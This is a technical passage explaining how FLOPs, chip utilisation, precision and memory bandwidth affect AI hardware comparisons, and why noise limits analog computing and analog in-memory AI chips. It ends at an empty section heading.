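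A 4-bit FLOP seems to be worth at least half a 16-bit FLOP in training. Peak throughput overstates the advantage of 4-bit chips by a larger factor. NVIDIA's GB200 can do four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and its GB300 can do six times as many. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that 4-bit training was only about 20% faster overall. Hu measured a gain of 47% with NVIDIA's standard software and 102% with his own. The gains are smaller than the peak figures because much of a training step still uses higher precision, and calculating scales and rearranging numbers takes time.

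### The roofline model

An arithmetic unit can only work on numbers that have reached it. Suppose a program performs *F* operations and moves *Q* bytes between the chip and its memory. If the chip has a peak throughput of *R* operations per second and a memory bandwidth of *B* bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least *F*/*R* seconds and the data movement at least *Q*/*B*. The two can overlap, so the program takes at least as long as the slower of them. Dividing *F* by that time gives the highest attainable rate:

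$$\text{attainable rate} = \min\left(R,\; B \times \frac{F}{Q}\right)$$

*F*/*Q* is the number of operations per byte. On a graph, the attainable rate rises with *F*/*Q* until it reaches *R* and then stays flat, so engineers call this the roofline model.

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program needs about 295 operations per byte to reach the chip's peak arithmetic rate. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in 16 bits takes 1.1 trillion operations. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves 403 million bytes, or one byte for every 2,700 operations, so arithmetic is easily the bottleneck. To multiply one such matrix by a single column of numbers, the chip reads 134 million bytes and does only one operation per byte. That takes 40 microseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the matrix. With 256 columns,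 the chip does 256 times as many FLOPs in about 43 microseconds.

### The H100 and the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to stay within US export limits based on peak throughput. It has less than a sixth of the H100's 16-bit throughput but more memory bandwidth. The H20 figures below come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and agree with Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The throughput figure for the H200, an H100 with better memory, comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

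| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 16-bit operations per byte needed to reach peak | 295 | 37 | 206 |
| Most tokens per second for one user, 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits | 48 | 57 | 69 |

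The last row follows from the fact that language models generate text one token at a time, and each token requires every weight. At 8 bits each, 70 billion weights fill 70 GB, which the chip must read from memory for every token. An H100 can read at most 3.35 TB a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second. The limit for an H20 is about 57. Memory bandwidth sets these limits, not arithmetic. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so at 48 tokens a second the H100 uses only 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

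For a single user, the H20 can generate text about 19% faster than the H100, although its peak throughput is 6.7 times lower. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* gave a similar estimate of over 20% before the H20 entered mass production. The H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100 but can generate text 43% faster.

The H100 regains its lead when it serves many people at once. The chip can read each weight once and use it for everybody's next token, so the number of operations per byte rises with the number of users. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, with about 2,100 tokens per second in total. From 45 users onwards the H100 is ahead, and with several hundred it could be 6.7 times as fast. (This ignores the attention values that the chip has to store for each user. An H100 has only 10 GB left for them, so in practice a company would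 split the model over several chips.)

Long prompts also favour the H100, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together. At peak throughput, a 10,000-token prompt takes 0.7 seconds on the H100 and 4.7 seconds on the H20. If the model then writes a 500-token answer, the total is about 11 seconds on the H100 and 13 on the H20, but with a 1,000-token prompt the H20 finishes first.

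### Utilisation in training runs

Pre-training processes huge batches of tokens together, so arithmetic rather than memory is usually the main limit. Even so, the chips spend much of their time idle. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines the standard measure, model FLOPs utilisation:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs required per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

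Small groups of chips can achieve fairly high utilisation. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models that took 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 59.2 days on four H100s. Those chips could have done 2.03 × 10²² FLOPs in that time, so average utilisation was about 45%. Utilisation can be much lower in larger runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 21% on up to 512 GPUs, with peaks of 31%.

Chips in a large cluster have to exchange results after each step, and those that handle later layers must wait for those that handle earlier ones. When a chip fails, the run stops and restarts from a saved copy. Very small models also waste time because they need so little arithmetic per step that fixed overheads dominate, as happened with the smallest Neurograf model. EngGPT2's utilisation fell to about 8% in a later training stage, which its developers attribute to extra processing that depended on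 the content of the text.

The definition also leaves out repeated calculations. To save memory, a chip can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when it needs them. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GPUs with a reported utilisation of 26%, or 33% with the repeated calculations included.

The choice of peak makes a larger difference. One of Hu's 4-bit runs achieved 86% utilisation against the chip's 16-bit peak. The same run achieved 14% to 22% against the chip's 4-bit peak, which is four or six times as high.

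Low utilisation doesn't make the completed FLOPs any less useful. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs at 20% utilisation used the same compute as one trained with 10²⁴ at 40%, but needed twice as much chip time. Utilisation therefore matters when comparing chips by peak throughput, or when estimating training compute from the number of chips and days.

### FLOPs, speed and MLPerf

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani et al., 2021) shows that FLOPs, parameters and speed can rank the same models in opposite orders. A model that reuses a layer, for example, has fewer parameters but does no less arithmetic. A developer can therefore make a model look efficient by reporting only the most flattering number, perhaps without realising it. *The Framework Tax* (2023) adds that a FLOP count ignores how much of the work a chip can do in parallel, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that it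 also omits memory access and communication.

Timing a whole task avoids these problems. MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, specifies a model, a dataset and a target quality, and measures how long each computer system takes to reach the target. If a faster chip needs more training steps because its arithmetic is less precise, the time those steps take counts against it. Because the benchmark compares systems at matched accuracy, nobody has to decide how many FLOPs an operation is worth. This would be useful for analog chips, where noise limits precision.

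An MLPerf time measures a whole system, however, including its software and the connections between chips, so it gives little information about how one chip would perform in a different system. Manufacturers choose which systems to enter and tune them carefully, and ordinary customers may not match their results. The tasks are also much smaller than the largest training runs, so a short benchmark could easily miss a failure like the one Agrusa and colleagues saw after 300 billion tokens. An outsider can't use MLPerf to estimate the training compute of a secret model, and a regulator can't use it to classify a model that nobody has trained yet.

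### The size of the corrections

Defenders of FLOP counts can reply that these corrections are small for large training runs on similar chips, and for pre-training they are mostly right. If the count is calculated from a model's size and training data, only precision affects what each FLOP is worth, by at most a factor of 2 in the calculation above. If the count is estimated from the number of chips and days of training, utilisation adds uncertainty of about a factor of 2, since the runs above averaged between 21% and 45% in their main stages. Both factors are small compared with the differences in method described in the previous section, where some well-known developers' models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others.

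Peak throughput also predicts training time reasonably well. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could do the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs used to train Chinchilla in about 17 days, and 1,000 H20s would need about 115. The H20s might be slightly faster because their memory is fast relative to their arithmetic, but they could not match the H100s' 17 days even at full utilisation.

For text generation with few users, the ratio of peak FLOP throughput between the H100 and H20 misstates their relative speed by a factor of 8. Peak ratios may also become less accurate for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at each task. The company Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks to produce over 100 million attempts for one model, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Running many attempts at once makes better use of a chip's arithmetic units.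 But during long attempts, the chip must also read back a growing store of attention values for each one, so memory bandwidth can remain the limit.

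## Why do errors stay small in digital circuits and build up in analog ones?

A digital circuit restores its signals at every step, so a small error disappears before it can combine with the next one. An analog circuit can't do this because every signal level is a permitted value, and nothing distinguishes a slightly wrong signal from a right one. Analog errors therefore build up from stage to stage. Reducing them takes more energy, about four times as much for each extra bit of precision once thermal noise is the main limit. Analog hardware can use little energy at low precision but needs an impractical amount at high precision, so no single rate can convert its operations into FLOPs.

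### Signal restoration and noise margins

Suppose 0 volts stands for 0 and 1 volt stands for 1 in a logic circuit. Neighbouring wires, ripples in the power supply and the random motion of electrons disturb the voltage, so a 0 may arrive at the next gate (a small circuit that does one logical operation) as 0.12 V. The gate has a threshold at 0.5 V, and any input below that has the same effect as an exact 0. The gate then produces its own output from the power supply, at very nearly 0 V or 1 V, so it does not pass on the 0.12 V error.

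The distance from a level to the threshold is the noise margin, here 0.5 V. (Real gates respond unreliably to a band of voltages around the threshold, so their margins are smaller.) If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds a margin of κ standard deviations is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\kappa}\,e^{-\kappa^2/2}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05 V, the margin is ten standard deviations, and the gate fails about once in 10²³ operations. Even that can be too often, because a chip with ten billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, would make an error every three or four hours. At eleven standard deviations, it would make one about every 17 years, and at twelve, about every two million years. Real chips fail more often because some disturbances, such as cosmic rays, don't follow the bell curve.

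Restoration also works with more than two levels. Sarpeshkar's patent *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*, which grew out of a 1998 application, describes a circuit with any number of levels and a threshold between each neighbouring pair. But extra levels leave less room for noise. With four levels between 0 V and 1 V, each level is only 0.17 V from the nearest threshold, and the same noise would cause an error roughly once in 1,500 operations. With 256 levels, the margin is 0.002 V, and the circuit would nearly always pick the wrong level. An analog signal has no gaps between its levels, so it has no margin.

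### Noise in a chain of analog stages

Suppose a signal passes through 100 analog stages. Each stage should output the signal unchanged, but adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the signal's full range. If the noise is independent between stages, the variances add, so the total standard deviation is √100 × 1%, or 10%.

Engineers often express such errors in effective bits, the number of digital bits whose rounding error would be equally large. Rounding to *b* bits divides a range *R* into 2ᵇ steps, and the rounding errors have a standard deviation of one step divided by √12. Analog noise with standard deviation σ therefore corresponds to

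$$b = \log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{\sigma\sqrt{12}}\right)$$

| Analog stages | Random error | Effective bits | Error if every stage is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.5 | 100% |

Another common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the noise voltage quadruples this ratio and adds one effective bit. A sine wave that fills the range has a ratio of 1,250 when the noise voltage is 1% of the range, and 12.5 when it is 10%.

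The 10% figure depends on the design of the chain. A stage that shrinks or amplifies its input does the same to the noise from earlier stages. Feedback can correct some errors, but no later stage can recover the original value from the signal alone.

In a chain of 100 digital gates with ten-standard-deviation margins, the chance of any error is less than 10⁻²¹. This figure somewhat overstates digital hardware's advantage, because each gate handles only one bit. An analog circuit can add two numbers by joining two currents on one wire. According to Sarpeshkar's patent, a typical digital circuit needs 224 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers.

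### Rounding in digital arithmetic

Restoration protects the bits of a number, but arithmetic on those bits can still be inexact. For example, BF16 rounds 1 + 0.001 back to 1, so a program that adds 0.001 to 1 a thousand times in that format ends with 1 instead of 2, even though every gate worked correctly.

Rounding errors can build up, as analog errors can. However, a program run again on the same inputs normally repeats them exactly, and a programmer can reduce them by using more bits. With 32-bit numbers, the thousand additions give 2 to within about 0.00006. Using more bits takes more transistors, but the individual transistors don't need to be more precise.

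### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Signal restoration relies on working gates. Computers in the early 1950s used vacuum tubes that often failed, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether engineers could still build a reliable machine from them. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), he assumed that each gate gives the wrong output with a small probability ε, independently of the others.

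Without protection, even a digital machine loses its information under this assumption. If a loop stores one bit by passing it through a gate over and over, the probability that the bit is still right after *s* cycles is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)^s$$

With ε at 0.5%, the bit is correct 68% of the time after 100 cycles. After 500, it is correct barely more than half the time, so the output is almost unrelated to the value originally stored.

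Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so 10% becomes 2.8%. The voting gate can fail too, which makes the new error rate

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If each voter's error probability, ε, is below 1/6, repeated voting settles at a stable error rate, which is about 10% for ε = 8%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the voters introduce errors faster than they remove them, and the output's error rate drifts towards 50%. Von Neumann's proof for complete circuits required ε below 0.73%. Its method roughly tripled the number of gates with each logical step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates.

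His second construction, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires that should all carry the same bit. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires are active and 0 if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each logical operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes a majority vote in each group. If 20% of the wires are wrong, one stage reduces the error rate to 10.4%, a second to 3.0% and a third to 0.3%, provided the voting gates work. This is signal restoration again, applied to the fraction of active wires instead of a voltage.

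With ε at 0.5%, the bundle's margin against malfunction is about 0.062√*N* standard deviations. By the Gaussian formula, 26,000 wires would give a margin of ten standard deviations. Von Neumann considered a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 microseconds. To average eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. Multiplexing uses 3*N* gates for each original one, so the machine would need about 100 million tubes. He called the technique impractical for the technology of his day. But reliability rises steeply with bundle size, and making the bundles 25% larger would have made the machine 1,600 times as reliable.

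The weakest assumption is that errors occur independently. If the supply voltage dips and all the wires in a bundle fail together, 14,000 copies are no better than one. Von Neumann acknowledged that real error rates would vary with a gate's inputs, its history and its surroundings. He also warned that feedback could preserve mistakes, which is why the wires need shuffling. Gács (1986) stressed that stored information decays and that a machine must actively maintain it.

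Von Neumann also considered an analog use of the bundles, in which the fraction of active wires represents any number from 0 to 1. This carries more information with fewer components, but it is less precise. Suppose two bundles of 20,000 wires are each half active, and the machine multiplies them by pairing up their wires. Even if every gate is perfect, chance determines how many active wires are paired with each other, so the result has a random error of about 0.18% of the range, equivalent to about 7.3 effective bits. The same 20,000 wires can carry either one extremely reliable bit or a number with this limited precision. Reaching 8 effective bits would take more than twice as many wires, and each further bit would quadruple the number.

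### The price of an extra bit

The same fourfold price applies to voltages. Heat keeps electrons in random motion, which disturbs the voltage on a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, gives the size of this thermal noise as proportional to √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *C* the capacitance. To halve the noise, an engineer needs a capacitor four times as large, which takes four times as much energy to charge. Combining this with the formula for effective bits gives the energy for a signal with a voltage range *V*:

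$$E = CV^2 = 12\,kT \times 4^b$$

Going from 4 bits to 8 in an analog circuit therefore multiplies the energy by 4⁴, or 256. A digital circuit needs only more wires and gates. An 8-bit adder is about twice the size of a 4-bit one. A simple multiplier, which combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, is about four times the size.

| | 4 to 8 bits | 8 to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Analog circuit, where thermal noise is the limit | 256× | 65,536× |
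| Digital adder | 2× | 2× |
| Simple digital multiplier | About 4× | About 4× |

Sarpeshkar gives the example of increasing the precision of addition from 8 to 16 bits. He estimates that an analog circuit would need "almost" 65,536 times as much power or chip area to do this.

This comparison assumes that one wire carries the whole number, that speed stays the same, and that thermal noise sets the limit. The last assumption may well be false at 4 bits. For 4 bits at room temperature and a range of 1 V, the formula gives a capacitor of only 0.013 femtofarads, while the smallest that Murmann considers are a little under one femtofarad. A capacitor of 0.5 femtofarads would already keep thermal noise low enough for 6.7 effective bits, and 8 bits would take 3.3 femtofarads. If 0.5 femtofarads were the smallest practical size, going from 4 bits to 8 would take about 6.5 times the energy, not 256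 times. Energy would begin to quadruple with each added bit only at about 7 bits.

The voltage range *V* cancels out of the energy formula, so lowering the voltage of an analog circuit saves no energy at the same precision. At half the voltage, the circuit needs four times the capacitance to stay as precise. In a digital gate, halving the supply voltage cuts the switching energy to about a quarter. An article in ACM Queue calls the shrinking of chip components "a mixed blessing" for analog circuits and notes that very low supply voltages can make their performance worse.

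### Sarpeshkar's hybrid

Analog circuits start with an advantage, however, because they can do some arithmetic directly through the physics of their components. Joining two wires adds their currents, and a current that flows for a set time delivers a charge equal to the current multiplied by the time. A digital circuit needs many switches for each of these operations.

Sarpeshkar (1998) argued in *Analog Versus Digital* that the most efficient machine would combine analog and digital computation and spread its information over many wires, each with the best signal-to-noise ratio. He thought the brain probably works this way. By the fourfold rule, one wire with 8 bits of precision uses 4⁸, or 65,536, units of energy. Two wires with 4 bits each use 2 × 4⁴, or 512, units, and four wires with 2 bits each use 64. These savings are upper limits, since the machine also needs energy to pass information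 between the wires and restore their signals.

His patent describes such a machine. In one version, each analog channel stores its part of the number as charge on a capacitor. When the capacitor is full, it resets to zero and sends a pulse that adds a small, fixed charge to the neighbouring channel, like carrying a 1 in addition. After a few analog stages, a restoring circuit moves the signal in each channel to the nearest permitted level.

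Signals must be restored often, before noise can push them past a threshold. Suppose a channel has four levels and each analog stage adds 1% noise. After three stages, the noise is 1.7% and the nearest threshold is 16.7% away, more than nine standard deviations. If the machine waits 100 stages, the noise is 10%, and it restores a signal that began on one of the middle levels to the wrong level about one time in ten. Restoration then makes the error permanent. Even when it works, restoration discards any information between the levels, so the machine gives up some of the continuity that made it analog.

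Engineers have since found other ways to divide precision among devices. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) describes how J. Joshua Yang's team combined low-precision memristors, devices that store a value as electrical resistance, to compute with high precision. No single device has to be extremely precise, but the additional devices take up space and use energy, so a fair comparison has to count them.

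### The crossover

Murmann puts the crossover between analog and digital energy use at roughly 8 bits of precision. Below that, analog multiply-accumulates can use less energy because their circuits are simpler. He illustrates this with a sketch instead of measured curves, so 8 bits is a rule of thumb.

The crossover, the precision at which analog and digital multiplication use the same energy, should move quite slowly as technology changes. Suppose an analog multiplication uses four times as much energy for each extra bit, a digital one uses energy in proportion to the square of the number of bits, and at 4 bits the digital one uses 20 times as much as the analog one. The crossover is then at 7 bits. If the digital circuit uses only 5 times as much energy at 4 bits, the crossover is at 5.7 bits, and if it uses 100 times as much, the crossover is at 8.4 bits. Changing analog's advantage at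 4 bits by a factor of 20 therefore moves the crossover by less than 3 bits.

Digital circuits can also compete with analog ones on energy at the lowest precision. In a binary neural network, whose weights and inputs are single bits, multiplication needs only one simple gate. Murmann reports that analog prototypes use about 4 femtojoules or less per multiply-accumulate, and that similar all-digital designs come close. He concludes that analog processing is not necessarily "a game changer" for such networks. He calculates that a mixed analog-digital circuit could use less than 10 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits.

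These figures cover arithmetic and the circuits around it, but a complete chip may spend most of its energy elsewhere. The arithmetic for a 16-bit digital multiply-accumulate takes about 75 femtojoules on an older manufacturing process, and a lower-precision operation on a newer process can take less than 10. But it has been hard to get digital designs below 150 to 200 femtojoules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, because the circuit must also fetch the numbers from memory. An analog design that improved only the arithmetic would therefore save little. Murmann argues for analog largely because it can keep weights where the chip uses them and add up the results on a shared wire.

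### Errors in long sums

A neural network mostly computes long sums of products, and when a circuit adds the products, their independent errors partly cancel. Suppose it adds 10,000 products, each with a typical size of 1 and a random error of 0.01. The total error is about √10,000 × 0.01, or 1. If all the products are positive, the sum is about 10,000, so the relative error is only 0.01%. If their signs are random, the products partly cancel too, so the sum is typically about 100 in size and the relative error is 1%, the same as for a single product.

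This cancellation makes some large analog sums practical. Murmann considers a binary network that adds charges from capacitors whose sizes vary by 1%. The sum would need more than 10,000 terms before the typical error reached one count.

Unlike thermal noise, the error from a wrongly sized capacitor is the same every time. The errors of different capacitors partly cancel within one sum, but the remainder reappears whenever the chip repeats the calculation. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces random noise to a tenth, using 100 times the energy, but doesn't reduce the error from the capacitors.

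Errors add up faster when they are all in the same direction. If each of the 10,000 products is 0.01 too high, the total is too high by 100 instead of by about 1. When positive and negative products nearly cancel, that error is as large as the answer. Drift, a gradual change in stored values or operating conditions, can cause errors in the same direction across a whole array. Engineers can measure a fixed error and subtract it, but they have to repeat the measurement if the error drifts. Converting each sum to a digital number keeps its error from growing but doesn't remove the error already there.

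### Machines with exact real numbers

All the machines discussed so far have limited precision, so a digital machine can imitate them by using enough bits. An ideal analog machine might store exact real numbers, with infinitely many digits. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks that have a fixed number of neurons, feed their outputs back in as inputs and use exact real weights. Given exponential time, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including questions that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer with unlimited memory, can answer.

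The extra power comes from the weights. A single real number can store the answers to a yes-or-no question for every possible input, with each digit after the decimal point set to 1 for yes or 0 for no. A network with that number as a weight can find any answer by shifting the digits out one at a time. Such a network could even solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. But no program can calculate the digits for that problem, so nobody would know what value to give the weight.

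The network can compute less when its time is limited. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so searching the whole list takes exponential time. In polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the network can reach only a polynomial number of digits. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that it can then compute the same things as digital circuits of polynomial size, with a different circuit allowed for each input length. Such circuits can still do some things that a Turing machine cannot. Even so, Siegelmann and Sontag thought these networks were unlikely to solve NP-hard problems quickly. These problems include many scheduling puzzles, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them.

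*Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) measures how much information a network's weights contain, roughly by the length of the shortest program that can produce their digits within a time limit. Networks whose weights contain more information can solve more problems. A network that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve must therefore have weights that already contain information no Turing machine could produce.

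Exact weights are also physically unrealistic. By the energy formula above, holding one voltage to 100 effective bits of precision would take 8 × 10⁴⁰ joules, about as much as the Sun emits in 7 million years. A digital computer can store a 100-bit number in 100 memory cells.

### The effect of noise

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (journal version 1998) that even arbitrarily small noise removes this extra power. The proof covers machines that work in discrete steps, keep their internal values within a limited range, and must give the right answer with a fixed level of reliability. Noise blurs nearby values together, so only finitely many states can be reliably told apart. The machine can then do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. For example, it could not check whether brackets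 match in strings of unlimited length, because counting the open brackets would eventually take more states than it has.

A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so it too is strictly a finite automaton, although it has an enormous number of states. The theorem therefore doesn't make noisy analog machines less powerful than real digital ones. It shows that exact real numbers give no usable advantage when there is noise, but it doesn't establish whether a particular analog chip has enough states to be useful.

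In 1999, Maass and Sontag proved a stricter limit for Gaussian noise and other noise that can push the machine from any state to almost any other. Under such noise, only a limited number of the most recent inputs can reliably affect the machine's answer. It therefore can't determine whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0, which an ordinary finite automaton can do. They also showed how to build noise-resistant networks without feedback, which process an input in a fixed number of steps and so don't need to store anything indefinitely.

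A digital memory made from gates with Gaussian noise is subject to the same limit. Von Neumann's loop, with an error rate of 0.5%, loses its bit within a few hundred cycles. A memory cell with a margin of ten standard deviations, refreshed a billion times a second, loses its bit after about four million years on average.

### Analog equations and polynomial time

Noise theorems leave open whether analog machines without magical weights could still be much faster than digital ones. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly addressed this in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations of Polynomial Length* (2017). They modelled an analog computer as a set of quantities that change continuously, where a polynomial formula gives each quantity's rate of change. A simple example is

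$$y_1' = y_2, \qquad y_2' = -y_1$$

Starting from *y*₁ = 0 and *y*₂ = 1, the two quantities trace out a sine and a cosine.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much computation such a machine does. Multiplying every rate by 1,000 makes the machine follow the same path in a thousandth of the time, and the mathematics doesn't limit this speedup. Bournez and colleagues therefore measured the length of the path, which stays the same. They proved that a problem has a polynomial-time digital solution exactly when one of these analog systems can solve it along a path of polynomial length. The result assumes exact equations without noise, but it also requires a clear gap between the outputs for yes and no, and the coefficients can't encode a list of answers.

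So under these assumptions, a digital computer can match the analog machine with at most a polynomial slowdown, which may still be enormous. If one machine takes *n* steps and the other takes a million times *n*², both count as efficient under the theorem. But for *n* = 1,000, the first takes a thousand steps and the second takes a trillion.

For the same reason, none of the other theorems can give a number of FLOPs per analog operation. They classify the problems a machine can solve as its inputs grow without limit. A buyer comparing two chips needs to know what resources each one needs for a task of a particular size, at a particular precision and error rate, and the theorems don't include that information.

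If noise limits an analog chip to 5 effective bits of precision when it multiplies a matrix, a digital chip can usually do the same job with 8-bit integers, using one multiply-accumulate for each one the analog chip performs. Simulating every voltage and current in the analog chip could easily take thousands of times as many operations, but the result would be no more useful to someone who only wanted the matrix product. For comparing AI hardware, the relevant count is the number of digital operations needed to do the same task equally well.

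## How does an analog AI chip compute, and what do its speed figures count?

Most analog AI chips store a neural network's weights in an array of memory devices and multiply an input by all of them at once. Engineers rate such a chip by counting the operations a digital chip would need to get the same result. This works reasonably well for the array, but the array is only part of a working system. One IBM design has an efficiency of 20 trillion operations per second per watt for an array at its peak, but only about 7 trillion for the whole system. A widely reported claim that an analog chip could be 1,000 times faster than a GPU is based on circuits nobody has built and a comparison with one of the GPU's thousands of cores.

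### One multiplication in a memory array

Engineers call this method analog in-memory computing. The array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device's conductance, or how easily current passes through it, represents a weight. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists many kinds of device that could do this. IBM's chips use phase-change memory, in which electrical pulses change how much of a tiny piece of material is crystalline and how much is amorphous. The material conducts well when crystalline and badly when amorphous.

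Suppose a layer has the same weights as the matrix multiplied by hand earlier, and its inputs are 2 and 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 2\\ 0.5 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 4\end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, a conductance of 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts represents an input of 1. Each input has its own row of the array, and each output has its own column.

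1. Engineers set the two devices in the left column to 15 and 20 microsiemens, and those in the right column to 5 and 30.
2. The chip applies 0.2 V to the top row and 0.1 V to the bottom row.
3. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance multiplied by the voltage. The devices in the left column pass 15 × 0.2 = 3 microamps and 20 × 0.1 = 2 microamps.
4. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the left column carries 5 microamps. The right column carries 1 + 3 = 4.
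5. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of each column turns the current into a number. An 8-bit converter with a range of 10 microamps has steps of 0.039 microamps. It reads the 5 exactly, as 128 steps, but rounds the 4 to 102 steps, or 3.98.

A device can't have a negative conductance, so chips use separate devices for positive and negative weights and subtract one current from the other. IBM's chips keep the voltage fixed and vary how long it stays on, so the pulse for an input of 2 is twice as long as the pulse for an input of 1. If a matrix is too large for one array, the chip splits it among several, converts their outputs to digital values and adds them.

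### The operations in one read

An array with 256 rows and 256 columns holds 65,536 weights, and each read performs one multiply-accumulate with every weight. The usual convention counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so each read counts as 131,072 operations. If the chip reads the array once every 100 nanoseconds, or 10 million times a second, the total is about 1.3 trillion operations per second (TOPS).

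Google's first AI chip also had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units, but it reached 92 TOPS by using each one 700 million times a second. The analog array's advantage is that each crossing needs only a few memory devices instead of a multiplier circuit, and the weights never move. An H100 generating text for a single user spends nearly all its time reading weights from memory and uses only 0.3% of its peak throughput. An analog array does its full 131,072 operations even for a single user's input.

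However, the chip benefits fully only if it holds the whole model. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES chip, which has 64 arrays of this size. It holds 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 16,700 chips. Each token passes through the model's layers in sequence, so with one user, most of those chips would be waiting at any moment. Their combined peak throughput is calculated as if they were all busy.

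A peak figure can also be based on a less accurate way of reading the arrays. HERMES reaches its maximum of 63.1 TOPS when it reads every array once per 133 nanoseconds, handling all four combinations of positive and negative weights and inputs together. Le Gallo and colleagues ran all their experiments in a more accurate mode that handles the four combinations separately. If each of the four steps takes as long as a normal read, throughput falls to about 16 TOPS.

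Higher input precision also reduces speed. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, represent an 8-bit input by a pulse of up to 255 nanoseconds, in one-nanosecond steps. With the same steps, a pulse of up to 100 nanoseconds can represent only about 100 values, or 6.7 bits. Using 8-bit inputs would therefore reduce the example array's speed from 1.3 TOPS to about 0.5.

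### Converters and array size

The exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can take 24 bits. Digital chips usually keep these sums at high precision, but an analog chip keeps only what its converters can read. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) explain in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that designers tend to choose low-precision converters because precise ones use so much space and energy.

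Columns also often have to share a converter range. If one column's current reaches 10 microamps while another's never exceeds 0.6, an 8-bit converter set for the larger current has only about 16 levels for the smaller one, the same number as a 4-bit converter. Karfakis and Gupta report that giving each column its own range would take extra circuitry about as large as the converter.

Larger arrays spread the energy used for conversion over more arithmetic. If each conversion takes 2 picojoules, that adds 8 femtojoules to each multiply-accumulate in a column of 256 devices. In a column of four, it adds 500 femtojoules, more than a good digital chip would use for the entire operation. The light-based chip in *LightIN* multiplies 4 × 4 matrices. *What is next for LLMs?* reports that in some optical designs for Transformers, converters took up more than half the chip.

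Wire resistance limits how large an array can be. Suppose each device in a 256-row column has a conductance of 30 microsiemens and an input of 0.2 V, with 2 ohms of wire between neighbours. If every device passed its full current, the voltage drop along the wire would be 0.4 V, twice the voltage applied. The devices would actually pass much less current than they should, so the sum would be wrong. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads and Energy Efficient Writes* (2026) aims for low-conductance devices for this reason, and because they use less energy.

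### Work outside the array

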